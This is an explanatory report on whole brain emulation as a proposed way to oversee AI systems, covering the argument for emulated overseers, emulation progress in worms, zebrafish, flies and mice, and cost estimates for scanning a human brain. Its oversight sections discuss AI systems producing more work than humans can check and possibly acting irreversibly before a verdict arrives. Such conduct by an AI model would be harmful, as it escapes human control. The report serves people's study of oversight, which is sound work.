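# Whole brain emulation for the oversight of AI: feasibility, cost and timelines

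## What is whole brain emulation, and why propose it for overseeing AI?

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the method that later writers have mostly kept: record the brain's structure in very fine detail, turn the record into software, and run the software on hardware powerful enough for it to behave much as the original brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being, and the Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), expects it to take a few more decades. Some people who worry about advanced AI would like it much sooner. A running emulation of a human being, or emulated person, would be a human mind that operators could copy like other software, and copies of a trustworthy person might be able to oversee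 AI systems that biological people can no longer follow.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when the combined signal is strong enough. The spike travels along a thin fibre to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Learning and memory depend on plasticity, which is lasting change in synapses and neurons. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and form and disappear over days and weeks, so a connectome captures a brain at a single moment.

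A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers reached this count by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting a portion. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the count against criticism of this method and of the small samples used.

The number of synapses is much less certain. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (LessWrong, 2026), djbinder uses 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) gives 180 to 320 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons says that a model with 600 synapses per neuron has five to ten times too few, which would imply roughly 260 to 520 trillion in the brain. The figure of 170 trillion is therefore at the low end, and any cost estimate that scales with the number of synapses could be too low by a factor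 of two or three for that reason alone.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation of a brain only has to match its outward behaviour, while an emulation has to produce that behaviour by the same internal causes. Sandberg and Bostrom formalise this by letting x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f turns that state and the inputs I into the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into output such as speech or movement. A model with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if its output stays within a set tolerance of the brain's output when both start in nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

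No model could pass a strict version of this test for long, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard does something the person might well have done, though not necessarily what they would have done.

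*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Schons told the Allen Institute that large language models are brain simulators "in a sense", since they reproduce some human behaviour with a different architecture, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers.

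Newer projects can be confused with whole brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Despite the word "twin", this differs from emulation, which would rebuild one person's brain from a scan of it.

The distinction matters for oversight because an overseer is most useful in situations that nobody anticipated. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, discusses the shortcut of training a large network to predict neural activity, as language models predict words. It raises the objection that such a network might match a human mind on familiar inputs but depart from it on new ones. A model built from the physical causes of neural activity gives better grounds for expecting human behaviour in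 both cases, to the extent that the model is accurate.

Researchers have no agreed standard for how accurate a brain emulation must be. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons proposes a lower bar that includes a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, several kinds of neural and non-neural cells, interacting chemical signals, full growth and pruning of connections, and a virtual body. Schons also calls it "absolutely unclear" how accurate an emulation would have to be to preserve a person's identity.

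### The three jobs

Making an emulated person involves scanning a brain, building a functional model, and running the two together on computers. Work on the scan and the model has to overlap.

Scanning records the structure of one particular brain. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces, and image every piece finely enough to see individual synapses. Software then traces each neuron from image to image and lists its connections. At this resolution, scanning destroys the tissue, so the person does not survive it biologically.

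The functional model is the set of rules for how neurons and synapses of each kind respond to input and change over time. A scan is a still picture that shows where a synapse is, how large it is and, with the right chemical labels, some of the proteins there. Researchers must learn how such a synapse behaves from living tissue, so Zanichelli and colleagues count recording brain activity as a core capability alongside mapping and modelling. djbinder's memo points out that the scan and the rules are of little use without each other, because the rules don't describe any particular person and the wiring can't be run without rules. Work on the model also has to start before the scan, because scanning destroys the brain and nobody can go back for something the model needs but the scan missed. The memo therefore puts early results from the model, and a successful trial on mice, before the scan of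 any person.

The last step is to run the resulting model on computers, which requires memory to store the state of every synapse, processing power to update it, and some substitute for a body and surroundings. Without that substitute, the emulated brain would have no sensory input and no way to act.

Much of the appeal of whole brain emulation is that it may not require a theory of how intelligence arises from the brain's parts. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that engineers instead need a complete inventory of those parts and the local rules by which they interact. They add that somebody must still know enough about brain function to decide which data to collect and to recognise when the model is wrong.

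### The argument for emulated overseers

An AI model is a file, and whoever holds it can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies around the clock, and each copy produces work every hour that an expert would need an hour to check. Checking all of it would take about 4,200 experts working forty-hour weeks. The company would probably check a sample, or have other AI systems check the rest, and then it would need a reason to trust those systems.

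The case for using emulated people as the checkers runs as follows:

1. There is a person whose values and judgement others have good reason to trust, and who agrees to a scan.
2. The emulation keeps that person's values and judgement, and goes on keeping them as it works and learns.
3. Operators can copy the emulation, and can perhaps run it faster than a biological brain.
4. With enough copies, or enough speed, emulated people can understand what AI systems are doing and intervene in time.

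If all four hold, human judgement could supervise AI on a scale that biological people cannot manage.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In its favour, an emulation would inherit its values from a person, whereas developers have to train values into an AI system and then test whether the training worked. One participant in the 2023 dialogue added that human minds mostly fail in human ways, which other people know how to recognise. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that an emulation would be aligned or mostly aligned AI "in a sense" (aligned AI has the goals that people want it to have). But the essay also warns that an emulated person who could think fast and modify their own mind would be very powerful and cut off from humanity. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports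 that scientists have no consensus on what counts as a good enough copy, and passes on a warning about people who cede their agency to a digital model that is not really them. Emulated oversight would deliberately cede agency in this way on everyone's behalf. djbinder doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI.

People have suggested uses for whole brain emulation other than oversight. One is to enhance an emulated person step by step into a superintelligence, and another is to study an emulated person as a working example of human values. Both need fewer copies than oversight does, but the first requires more trust in a mind that has been altered, and the second requires more understanding of the emulated mind.

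### More copies or faster thought

Using emulated people to oversee AI can mean two different proposals. In human-speed oversight, they think at about human speed or a small multiple of it, and the gain comes from copying them. In the fast version, they think hundreds or thousands of times faster than biological people. The 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* treats copying and speed as separate advantages, and mentions speed-ups of perhaps thousands or millions of times. djbinder expects the first emulations to run at one to five times human speed.

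N emulated people who each think s times faster than a biological person do N × s person-hours of work in an hour. But a judgement that takes one biological person T hours takes an emulated person T/s hours, and adding copies doesn't shorten this unless the work can be divided. For example, a review that needs eight hours of continuous thought takes eight hours at ordinary human speed, even with a million copies. It takes 96 minutes at five times human speed and about 29 seconds at a thousand times.

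Human-speed oversight can therefore handle the volume of AI work but not its pace. That is enough if operators can make AI systems wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. Otherwise, the verdict may arrive after the damage is done. Emulations running faster than humans would remove the wait if thinking is what takes the time. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If a tenth of the time goes to waiting for experiments or other people, faster thinking can make the job at most ten times faster. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by Gwern, uses the law to argue that a person shut in a room where time ran faster would achieve surprisingly little, but that most of that person's handicaps would shrink or vanish for an emulated brain. Reading and judging AI output seems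 well suited to this kind of speedup, since so much of the work is thinking.

Speed also makes the premise about lasting values harder to satisfy. An emulated person running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years every calendar year, and nobody knows what that would do to a human mind.

### From the 2008 roadmap to 2026

People first became interested in emulation for reasons other than overseeing AI. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology, held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The reasons they listed were scientific research, the economic effect of copyable brains, backup copies of individuals, and philosophy. They discussed AI as a field that might borrow from brain research and as a technology that might overtake emulation.

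Their most useful contribution was to write down what has to be true for emulation to work. The central assumption is scale separation, which means that at some level of detail between atoms and whole brains, a model can ignore everything smaller and still get the behaviour right. Lasers have this property, so engineers can model one without following each atom, but turbulent fluids don't. If brains lack it too, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside cells.

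The roadmap also ranks levels of success, from a parts list and a complete scan up to an emulation with most of one individual's memories and skills. The higher levels are an emulation that can fill a human job, one that is conscious, and one that counts as the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom set these higher levels aside as poorly understood. An overseer has to do a job, so the proposal needs an emulation at least one level above those they analysed.

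The safety argument was explicit by 2023, when the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. According to the opening of the 2023 dialogue, people who wanted AI to go well seemed to have two options, slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive. Uploading offered a third, which was to run the researchers faster. In this fast version, the emulated people would do research, not routine supervision. The dialogue, in which Sandberg took part, did not resolve Dalrymple's own worry that without a good model of plasticity, an upload might resemble the amnesic patient H.M., who could not form new memories.

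Schons, who led the 2025 report, initially hoped that emulation would reduce the risks of AI but is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing. In a 2026 memo, djbinder is more doubtful. He expects emulations to arrive only after AI has matched human abilities, and sees little use for them in making that transition safer unless the world stops developing more capable AI while emulation is developed.

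### What would have to be true

The proposal needs a whole series of conditions to hold together. If there were eight, each independent and each 80 percent likely, the chance of all eight would be about 17 percent. The real conditions are not independent, since powerful AI labour (AI able to do most of the thinking work of expert researchers, in large numbers) could help with several at once, so the sum is only a caution against judging the plan by its most plausible step. The conditions are these:

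- A scan can capture everything on which a person's judgement depends, at a resolution that microscopes can reach across a whole brain.
- The functional model is right about plasticity as well as about moment-to-moment signalling, so that the emulated person can learn on the job and remain the same person.
- There are enough computers to run a useful number of copies, at a useful pace.
- Governments or other funders will pay for the programme, and industry can supply the equipment.
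- Somebody can confirm that an emulation is sane and faithful before giving it authority, and can keep whoever controls its hardware from controlling its judgement.
- Emulated people do the work better than the alternatives that the same money would buy, such as biological people with AI tools.
- The research does not speed up or worsen dangerous AI by more than the oversight is worth.
- Emulated people arrive in time, either because powerful AI labour shortens the research or because a moratorium, an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, holds for long enough. If AI does the research, people will have to trust that AI to build its own overseers before any of those overseers exist.

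## How much of any animal's brain has been emulated so far?

Nobody has emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly, and models based on those maps reproduce a few behaviours. They have mapped only tiny fractions of mammal brains. The table compares five species, with figures mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

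| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | Largest recordings in living animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several worms | About 150 neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, error correction unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, once a second |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Most of the brain, but usually without separating single neurons |
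| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, partly corrected | About 1 million neurons, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly uncorrected | Very small patches, in hospital patients |

Most of the animal recordings come from calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it is active, so researchers breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when this happens, and film the glow through a microscope. The glow changes slowly, so separate spikes usually blur together. No experiment has yet captured every spike from nearly every neuron in any animal.

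### The worm

Biologists published the first connectome of the worm in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. Forty years later, no one has emulated the worm's nervous system, mainly because biologists know how its neurons are connected but not the rules for how they behave.

Those rules have to come from living worms, which are hard to study. Direct electrical recording requires cutting the animal open and holding it still, and reaches only a few cells at a time. Calcium imaging works in a crawling worm, but its body bends constantly and the software loses track of which neuron is which. Researchers first used light to switch on chosen worm neurons, a technique called optogenetics, in 2005. When Randi and colleagues used it in 2023 to test 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently from what the connectome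 implied. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they share no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act this way, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation accounts for them.

The most detailed recent worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. The team divided each neuron into segments less than two micrometres long and gave it up to 14 types of ion channel, the pores through which electrical current enters and leaves a cell. They checked five model neurons against electrical recordings and used them to set the parameters of neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity resembled calcium recordings. The network drives 96 muscles in a virtual body,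 which moves through simulated fluid and sends sensory signals back to the network.

BAAIWorm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, and it crawls badly if the connections are missing. This is a real but narrow achievement, because the model has fewer than half the worm's neurons and one main behaviour. The team also tuned the network to match recorded activity, so its agreement with such recordings is partly a result of the tuning. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, uses the complete connectome with simpler neurons and reproduces forward and backward crawling, avoidance and turns.

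### The larval zebrafish

In young zebrafish, recording brain activity is further along than mapping the wiring, because the animals are transparent. ZAPBench, a public dataset, contains two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish as it responds to moving patterns, flashes and other visual scenes. Researchers have trained neural networks on it to predict the fish's brain activity from the preceding moments. The predictions get less accurate further into the future. These networks don't include the fish's wiring, so they are simulations, not emulations.

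Models that do use wiring cover single circuits. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, including those that hold the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the connections. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies within each group of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish. This is a better kind of test than BAAIWorm's, but it tests a much smaller claim.

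A whole-brain version may soon be possible. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a preliminary dataset that combines activity and structure from the same larval fish. With such a pair, researchers can ask whether an individual's wiring predicts that individual's activity. They expect a fully proofread map of the zebrafish brain later. (Proofreading means correcting the errors that software makes when it traces neurons through brain images.)

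### The fruit fly

The fly has the best maps of any animal with a complex brain. FlyWire, a project led from Princeton, published the brain of an adult female in October 2024, with 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male on 3 September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Their map includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that move the legs and wings. The 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, reports 166,691 neurons. Reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A complete map of a female's brain and nerve cord has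 also been released.

Recording neural activity in the fly is harder than mapping its brain, because air-filled tubes run through the brain and scatter light, and the neurons are small and tightly packed. Modellers therefore have to guess much of the neurons' behaviour from the wiring.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far such guesses can go. They modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map, using the simplest neuron that still fires spikes. Each has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting level. When a neuron spikes, the voltage of every neuron it connects to changes by

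number of synapses × sign × *W*

where the sign is positive if the sending neuron excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts the sign from the look of the synapses. A neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires and resets. *W*, the effect of one synapse, is the same throughout the brain and is the only number that the team fitted. They set it using the known response of MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts, when the fly tastes sugar.

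Most of the tests concerned feeding. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they also shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded and eight triggered MN9. The team then tested a grooming circuit. When they activated touch-sensing neurons in the antennae, activity spread to a small set of neurons already known to control antennal grooming.

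The model's often-quoted accuracy of 91 percent is the share of 164 experimental predictions that were right, most of them about which neurons respond to a stimulus or affect a behaviour. It does not mean that the model reproduces 91 percent of a fly's behaviour or brain activity. Accuracy can also be high partly because few neurons have an effect, as the largest single experiment shows. Shiu and colleagues switched on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the mouthparts extended. Of the 11 types the model predicted would cause this, 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types made the mouthparts extend, so a rule that always answered "no" would have scored 87 percent. The model found 10 of those 14 with one false alarm, which is more informative than its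 accuracy and still impressive for a model with one fitted number.

Each test also involves very little of the brain. Neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, and even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400. This silence at rest causes some of the model's errors. A type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons, but in the model those neurons are already silent, so inhibiting them changes nothing. Another error involved a type of neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

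### The fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to Futurism, the announcement attributed these behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits. On a promotional page, the company claims "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning." Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), contradicts the second claim and much of the first.

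The system joins Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated fly body with 87 joints, built by academic researchers. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and passes commands to separate controllers that move the joints. Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body.

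The brain model supplied the timing and direction of behaviour. Virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae, and the activity spread to descending neurons that triggered grooming. Sugar activated taste neurons and then the motor neuron MN9, which triggered feeding. Two types of descending neuron steered the walk, and another set its speed. The leg movements came from the controllers, which their developers had trained to imitate real flies. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each output neuron affected the body. Visual signals reached the brain model, but Eon calls them somewhat "decorative" because they had little effect on what the fly did. The escape response to an approaching object worked only when the brain model ran without a body.

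Eon compares this arrangement to predicting a car's motion from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they work together. EPFL reports in *Fruit fly brain shows how simple commands turn into complex behaviors* that real flies could still walk backwards without the wider network of descending neurons, but needed all of it to walk forwards or groom, both of which appear in Eon's video.

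A lifelike walk is also weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. In 2026, other neuroscientists connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Worms have no legs, but the hybrid walked realistically because of the trained network. Eon's system is more meaningful because it uses the fly's own wiring and known descending neurons, but nearly all the evidence for its brain model comes from the 2024 experiments on feeding and grooming. Eon says that its simulated fly does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour, and that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) disclose on their report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, that Shiu, one of the co-authors, owns shares in Eon.

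### Mouse and human cortex

The largest thoroughly studied piece of mammal brain is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The MICrONS consortium first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons over 14 sessions, then scanned the tissue. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had proofread over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

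No group has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme in 2023 to develop the methods, and its two largest scans aim for up to ten cubic millimetres each, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain. One of them, led by Harvard, appears to be continuing without NIH money after the agency's priorities changed in 2025. Eon says it has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with its own microscopes, but it has not yet turned the images into a connectome.

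Mouse models also cover regions, such as the Allen Institute's model of a column of visual cortex, which has 230,000 neurons. Billeh and colleagues built it by estimating the connections from many separate experiments and adjusting them until the firing matched recordings. They tested it by comparing its responses to moving stripes with those of real mice. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring, but a later study found that its pattern of electrical currents was wrong and had to change the connections to correct it.

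The largest map of human brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report, people had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but without a human connectome these simulations test the computers and provide little information about any person's brain.

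### Why data is the main barrier

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that brain models are "severely data-constrained", and that a lack of data limits them more fundamentally than computing does. The worm is the best evidence for this, because an ordinary home computer can run a model of its nervous system. If computing were the main obstacle, somebody would probably have emulated the worm by now. One graphics processor can run a model of an insect's brain. For mammals, memory and the links between chips are also serious limits, but a modeller with more of both still wouldn't know how strong each synapse is.

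Recording more activity may not settle such questions either. Many combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity, so a model can match a recording with the wrong combination. To tell the combinations apart, researchers need to switch neurons on and off and measure the effects, and they need molecular labels that most connectomes lack. Predicting activity without modeling the biology also takes a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead (around 0.7 seconds per step). They estimate that reaching 180 steps would take about 30 times as much data, from some 8,400 worms.

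Larger brains are harder to record because light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can't follow single neurons much deeper than a millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way of recording every neuron in a mouse. Researchers would have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry, using rules learned in animals small enough to check, so they want complete emulations of small animals first. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fly.

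### What a convincing emulation would have to show

Whether anyone meets that forecast will depend partly on how emulation is defined. The full 2025 report includes plasticity in its minimum requirements, but the shorter definition on the website of Zanichelli and colleagues doesn't mention it, and Shiu's model already meets much of that shorter definition. The stricter definition is the right one for judging whether emulated people could do a job.

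In a good test of an emulation, researchers would record one animal's brain activity, scan the same brain, and build the model using only part of the recordings. The model should then predict the rest, including the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. It should also be active at rest, which was not true of any model of the whole fly brain in 2025. In a virtual body, it should handle situations it was not tuned on, and it should fail if researchers shuffle its connections or replace them with a worm's.

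An emulated fish should also learn to avoid places where it has had electric shocks, about as quickly as real young zebrafish do, and remember for about as long. The closest model so far, published in September 2026, covers one circuit in the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish. Januszewski and Jain, whose team helped to map the circuit, call it the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain.

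Finally, an emulation should resemble the individual it came from. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and they keep the habit for days. An emulated fly should turn the way the original did, and if the original had learned to avoid a smell before the scan, the emulation should avoid it without further training.

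## What would it take to scan one human brain?

A human brain has 1.2 million times the volume of the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped so far. Scanning a whole brain in a year with the best electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machines and at least $100 billion. Expansion microscopy swells tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. In the 2026 memo, djbinder estimates that this method could do the same one-year scan with 16,000 microscopes for about $4 billion. Nobody has built the combination of chemistry and optics that this estimate assumes, and the same calculation for microscopes with finer optics gives $39 billion to $65 billion.

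### From a brain to a wiring diagram

A scan begins with fixation, in which technicians pump preservative chemicals through the blood vessels to lock the brain's proteins in place. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025), Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues ran fixative through anaesthetised mice for six minutes and then soaked the brains for another 8 to 12 hours. In a human brain, the chemicals would have to reach 2,400 times as much tissue before it began to decay.

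The next steps depend on the microscope. For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible, and cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes a machine that cuts about 4,000 sections a day and collects them on tape. If each section is three millimetres square, one machine cuts 1.44 cubic millimetres of tissue a day. A human brain would yield more than three billion such sections, and cutting them all in a year would take about 2,300 machines. Sections can also fold, warp or go missing, and each lost section leaves a gap in the path of every axon that ran through it.

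In expansion microscopy, technicians soak slices of brain in chemicals that form a gel and bind it to the proteins. They soften the tissue with heat and detergent, then add water, which makes the gel swell and moves the proteins further apart. Two rounds of this make the tissue about 16 times longer in each direction, or about 4,000 times larger in volume. A human brain expanded 24-fold in each direction could be over 3.5 metres long, so it would have to be expanded in pieces.

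The microscope records each piece as voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Tracing every neuron usually requires voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Software has to align the images before it can trace neurons from one to the next, and poor alignment causes many of the tracing errors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best software misaligns as few as 0.06 percent of image pairs, but an axon one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, which would still leave about 30 misalignments. Proofreaders then rejoin neurons that the software has split and separate those it has merged.

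### What each microscope can see

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | X-ray imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | Voxels about 4 nm wide, in sections 30–45 nm thick | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth | Below 40 nm in tiny samples |
| Speed of one instrument | 100–200 million voxels a second | 17 million voxels a second | One cubic millimetre a minute, but only at 300 nm |
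| Chemistry | Very little | Chosen proteins, up to about 20 | Mostly the density of metal stains |
| Largest volume at synapse resolution | About 1 mm³ | About 0.001 mm³ | Samples tens of micrometres across |

Electron microscopy has by far the best record. It produced the complete connectomes of the worm and the fly, and both cubic-millimetre maps of cortex, one of mouse cortex and one of human.

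Tavakoli and colleagues developed LICONN, the first method to trace all the neurons in a piece of brain tissue with a light microscope. To test it, they used mice in which a few neurons made a fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon, 880 micrometres in total, without seeing the fluorescence. The team then compared the tracings with the fluorescence and found one wrong path. This is impressive for a new method, but at the same rate, tracing a ten-centimetre axon would produce more than 100 errors.

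X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so using them could avoid most of the cutting. They also leave the sample intact for other microscopes. But the work requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and researchers already compete for time on these machines. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of synchrotrons in Asia and the Pacific, plans to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres. At the speed it has reached so far, this would take a little over two years. The images would show cells and long-range fibres but not individual synapses. Imaging at 15 nanometres would require 8,000 times as many voxels, and SYNAPSE has no plans to do this.

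### How many microscopes?

Researchers can measure the size of a scan in microscope-years. One microscope-year is the work of one microscope running for a year. A scan of 1,000 microscope-years takes 1,000 microscopes one year, or 200 microscopes five years.

The estimate for electron microscopy is scaled up from a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at ten nanometres per voxel. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and can sustain about 200 million voxels a second, so one of them would take about 80 years to scan the mouse brain, and twenty would take four years. Zanichelli and colleagues give this scan only as a projection, although the memo describes it as completed. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years, or twice that at the lower end of the machines' speed range.

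Zanichelli and colleagues price an advanced electron microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million. Buying 190,000 of them would cost between $95 billion and $1.9 trillion, and djbinder's figure of about $100 billion is near the bottom of that range. Multi-beam machines cost more than the cheapest microscopes, and an earlier model with 61 beams cost about $4 million. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that an hour of microscope time costs $1,000 to $5,000. Even at the lower rate, 190,000 microscope-years would cost about $1.7 trillion. An order this large would surely bring prices down, but $100 billion is best read as a minimum.

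The LICONN estimate is based on a scan by Tavakoli and colleagues, who imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. One microscope could repeat this about 1,350 times in a year and cover 1.3 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. That is more than electron microscopy would need, but the team used a standard microscope and did not try to optimise its speed.

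The memo's lower figure comes from replacing that microscope with ExA-SPIM, a faster one developed at the Allen Institute. djbinder puts ExA-SPIM's voxel rate at 56 times LICONN's, which reduces 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

No one has demonstrated this pairing, and there are two reasons to doubt the estimate. The first is that ExA-SPIM gets its speed partly from large voxels. Collins and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because, even in tissue expanded 24-fold, each voxel would cover about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres of the original brain, which is probably too coarse for tracing. Matching LICONN's voxels would take about 100-fold expansion, or new optics that capture much finer detail at the same speed. The second reason is the speed itself. Collins and colleagues report that ExA-SPIM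 can image 50 cubic centimetres a day, which at its finest voxel size is about 230 million voxels a second, or 14 times LICONN's rate. At that speed, the scan would need about 66,000 microscopes, costing $12 billion to $17 billion.

Collins and colleagues work out other combinations, also hypothetical. The table lists them alongside the estimates above. The last column gives the price of enough microscopes to finish the scan in one year, excluding labour, chemicals and computing.

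| Method | Basis | Microscope-years | Microscopes for a one-year scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61-beam electron microscope | Speed of the actual human cortex scan | 1.05 million | $4.2 trillion |
| 91-beam electron microscope | Projected from sustained speed | 190,000 | $95 billion–$1.9 trillion |
| Cheaper electron microscopes, at $500,000 each | Projected speed | 333,000 | $167 billion |
| LICONN as published | Measured speed | 900,000 | About $270 billion |
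| 24-fold expansion with existing light-sheet microscopes | Never combined | 373,000–545,000 | $39–65 billion |
| LICONN chemistry with optics 56 times faster | Never combined | 16,000 | $2.8–4 billion |
| 4.5-fold expansion with a high-resolution light-sheet microscope | Never combined | 11,000 | $3.4 billion |

The last row supports the memo's $4 billion only under a generous assumption. Collins and colleagues judge each method by its voxel size, which they acknowledge gives a best case. An ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about 250 nanometres, however small its voxels are. After 4.5-fold expansion, the blur would still cover about 55 nanometres of the original tissue, which is wider than the thinnest axons. The estimates for 24-fold expansion avoid this problem but are about ten times higher.

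Expanded tissue is also hard to cut without losing some of it. Collins and colleagues knew of no proper way to do this in 2024, but Tavakoli and colleagues have since found one that works on a small scale. They image a slab of gel, shave off most of it, and image the next slab so that it overlaps with what is left. After 12 rounds they had a continuous volume 205 micrometres deep. They usually expand slices 50 micrometres thick and have expanded some as thick as 300, whereas the memo assumes blocks one millimetre thick.

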